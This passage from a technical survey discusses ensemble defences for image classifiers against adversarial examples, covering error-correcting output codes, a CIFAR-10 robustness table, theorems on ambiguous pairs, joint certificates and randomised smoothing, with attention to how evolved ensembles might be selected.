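If the members answer 110100, the code for "bird" differs in one place, "airplane" in three and "frog" in five, so the ensemble chooses "bird" despite one member's error. In general, if any two codes differ in at least $d$ places, the ensemble can correct

$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

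errors. Here $d = 4$, so it can always correct one.

The columns determine how different the members are. The first two members in the example both learn to separate birds from airplanes and frogs, so they would probably make the same mistakes. Ten classes can be split into two groups in 511 ways, so there are many different tasks to choose from. Philippon and Gagné generate codes at random and replace rows until both the rows and the columns differ enough.

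Their sixteen-digit codes differ from each other in at least eight places, so up to three wrong digits can be corrected. An attacker may need to fool only four of the sixteen members, far fewer than in a majority vote. The design therefore relies on even four members with different tasks being hard to fool in the right combination.

Earlier versions saved computation by having groups of four members share most of their layers. Philippon and Gagné compared this with pairs that share layers and with fully independent members. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its last column shows accuracy under the most damaging of their attacks, which could change each colour value by at most 0.031.

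| Classifier | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 84.4% | 0% |
| Sixteen ordinary networks, averaged | 90.9% | about 0% |
| Sixteen-digit code, members share layers in fours | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| Sixteen-digit code, members share layers in pairs | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| Sixteen-digit code, independent members | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| Thirty-two-digit code, independent members | 86.6% | 25.0% |

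This is the best evidence so far that differences between members can hinder a white-box attacker. Separate training isn't enough, since sixteen ordinary networks were also trained independently and failed completely. Giving each member a different task may explain the gain, but the code-based members also used a different loss and trained for 1,000 passes instead of 400.

The 26.4% may fall further under other attacks. Philippon and Gagné allowed for the masking that had distorted the first evaluation, but every attack they list for this comparison uses gradients. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 26.4% when they kept any successful image that PGD passed through, instead of only its final one, which suggests that the search wasn't settling on good solutions. They also report each attack separately, whereas *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the best attack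 for each image, which could lower the figure again. Even without a further drop, 26.4% is well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' single adversarially trained network kept under PGD at about the same budget.

Philippon and Gagné also report that adversarial training makes their ensembles more robust if each member trains on perturbations made against it alone. A perturbation made against the whole ensemble may fool only four of the sixteen members, and the others would learn little from it.

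Codes of this kind would suit an evolutionary search because each member could inherit its column, train independently and differ from the others by design. The search would still need a strong attack to test which columns work well together.

### What has been proved

Testing a defence against attacks can reveal that it fails, but showing that it will hold requires a proof. The proofs available for ensembles guarantee quite different properties.

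Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, prove that two networks can make fewer errors than one on "ambiguous pairs", which are similar images from different classes. Defences that flatten the loss tend to make such pairs harder to separate. Two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with different labels form an ambiguous pair if

$$\|x_i - x_j\|_2 \le \frac{1}{J B \sqrt{C(\tilde\lambda^2 - \xi)}}$$

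where $C$ is the number of classes, $\tilde\lambda$ limits the curvature of the loss and $B$ limits a quantity computed from the network's weights and activations. $J$ is an adjustable number above 2, and $\xi$ is a constant no larger than $\tilde\lambda^2$.

The theorem covers fully connected networks that satisfy these limits and do reasonably well on such pairs. This means that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one image correctly with a score of at least $0.5 + 1/J$ and wrongly gives the other image the same label with a lower score. Its scores for the remaining classes must also be small. Under these assumptions, averaging the outputs of two networks or taking their maximum gives a lower expected error rate on the ambiguous pairs than using one network.

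The theorem covers only errors on unaltered images, so it puts no limit on how often an attack succeeds. It also doesn't give the size of the improvement or include a measure of diversity. Some difference between the networks is necessary, since two identical networks would make the same errors as one, but the theorem doesn't establish what kind or how much. It averages over networks drawn from a broad class, so it gives no guarantee for a particular pair selected by evolution, and it doesn't cover convolutional networks.

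Deng and Mu used the theory to design a training method, iGAT (interactive global adversarial training). It takes adversarial images that are hard for the whole ensemble and distributes them among the members, and it adds a loss term that targets the weakest members' worst failures. They report that iGAT improved existing ensemble defences by up to 17% in experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement.

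A certificate is closer to what a defender needs, because it proves that no perturbation within a given limit can change a network's answer for a particular picture. If two of an ensemble's three members are certified to classify the picture correctly under every such perturbation, the majority vote is also correct. This holds even if the two members are identical, so the guarantee does not depend on diversity.

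A joint certificate can succeed even when every member is vulnerable. For three voters it has to show that

$$V_1 \cap V_2 = V_1 \cap V_3 = V_2 \cap V_3 = \emptyset$$

so that no altered image fools two members at once. This is the problem addressed in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020), and it turns the premise about joint failures into something a defender could prove. Such a guarantee would depend directly on the members having different weaknesses. It would apply to evolved networks as well as any others, because only their final weights matter. The difficulty is scale: a vote of five has ten possible majorities of three to rule out, and a vote of 25 has about 5.2 million majorities of thirteen.

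Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the classifier as a sealed box. It classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the commonest answer. If that answer has a probability $p$ above one half, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then in the standard version no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius $R$ is 0.32. This limits the perturbation's overall length. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so a radius of 0.32 covers such a change only up to about 1.5/255.

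Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to an ensemble in *CEAR*. They train each member with a different amount of noise, so that attacks transfer less between members, and use the softened outputs of a teacher network as labels. One of their two voting rules gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy, the share of images a classifier gets right with a certificate of at least a given radius. They report higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, particularly at larger radii.

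Sadig and colleagues also designed the noise and the softened labels to obscure gradients. Any resistance to gradient attacks that comes from this is as suspect as in other defences that obscure gradients, but the certificate doesn't rely on that resistance.

The certified radius depends only on the noise level and how consistently the ensemble gives its answer, so a single network with the same consistency would get the same radius. Diversity can help only by making the ensemble's answer more consistent. Of the results discussed so far, only the bound in *TRS* includes a numerical measure of how networks differ, the similarity of two networks' gradients, and that bound often doesn't apply to real networks.

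Smoothing would work for evolved ensembles if their members can classify noisy images accurately. It would also make selection easier, because every combination can be tested on the same random noise, whereas each needs its own adversarial images. A search could run each network once on a fixed set of noisy images, store the outputs and use them to estimate the smoothed accuracy of any combination. With a thousand noisy copies of each of a thousand images, this takes a million evaluations per network, compared with 5 million gradient computations to train it for a hundred passes through CIFAR-10. The score doesn't use gradients, so selection couldn't reward gradient masking. The chosen ensemble would need fresh noise for its final certificate, because the search would have favoured combinations that happened to do well on the stored copies.
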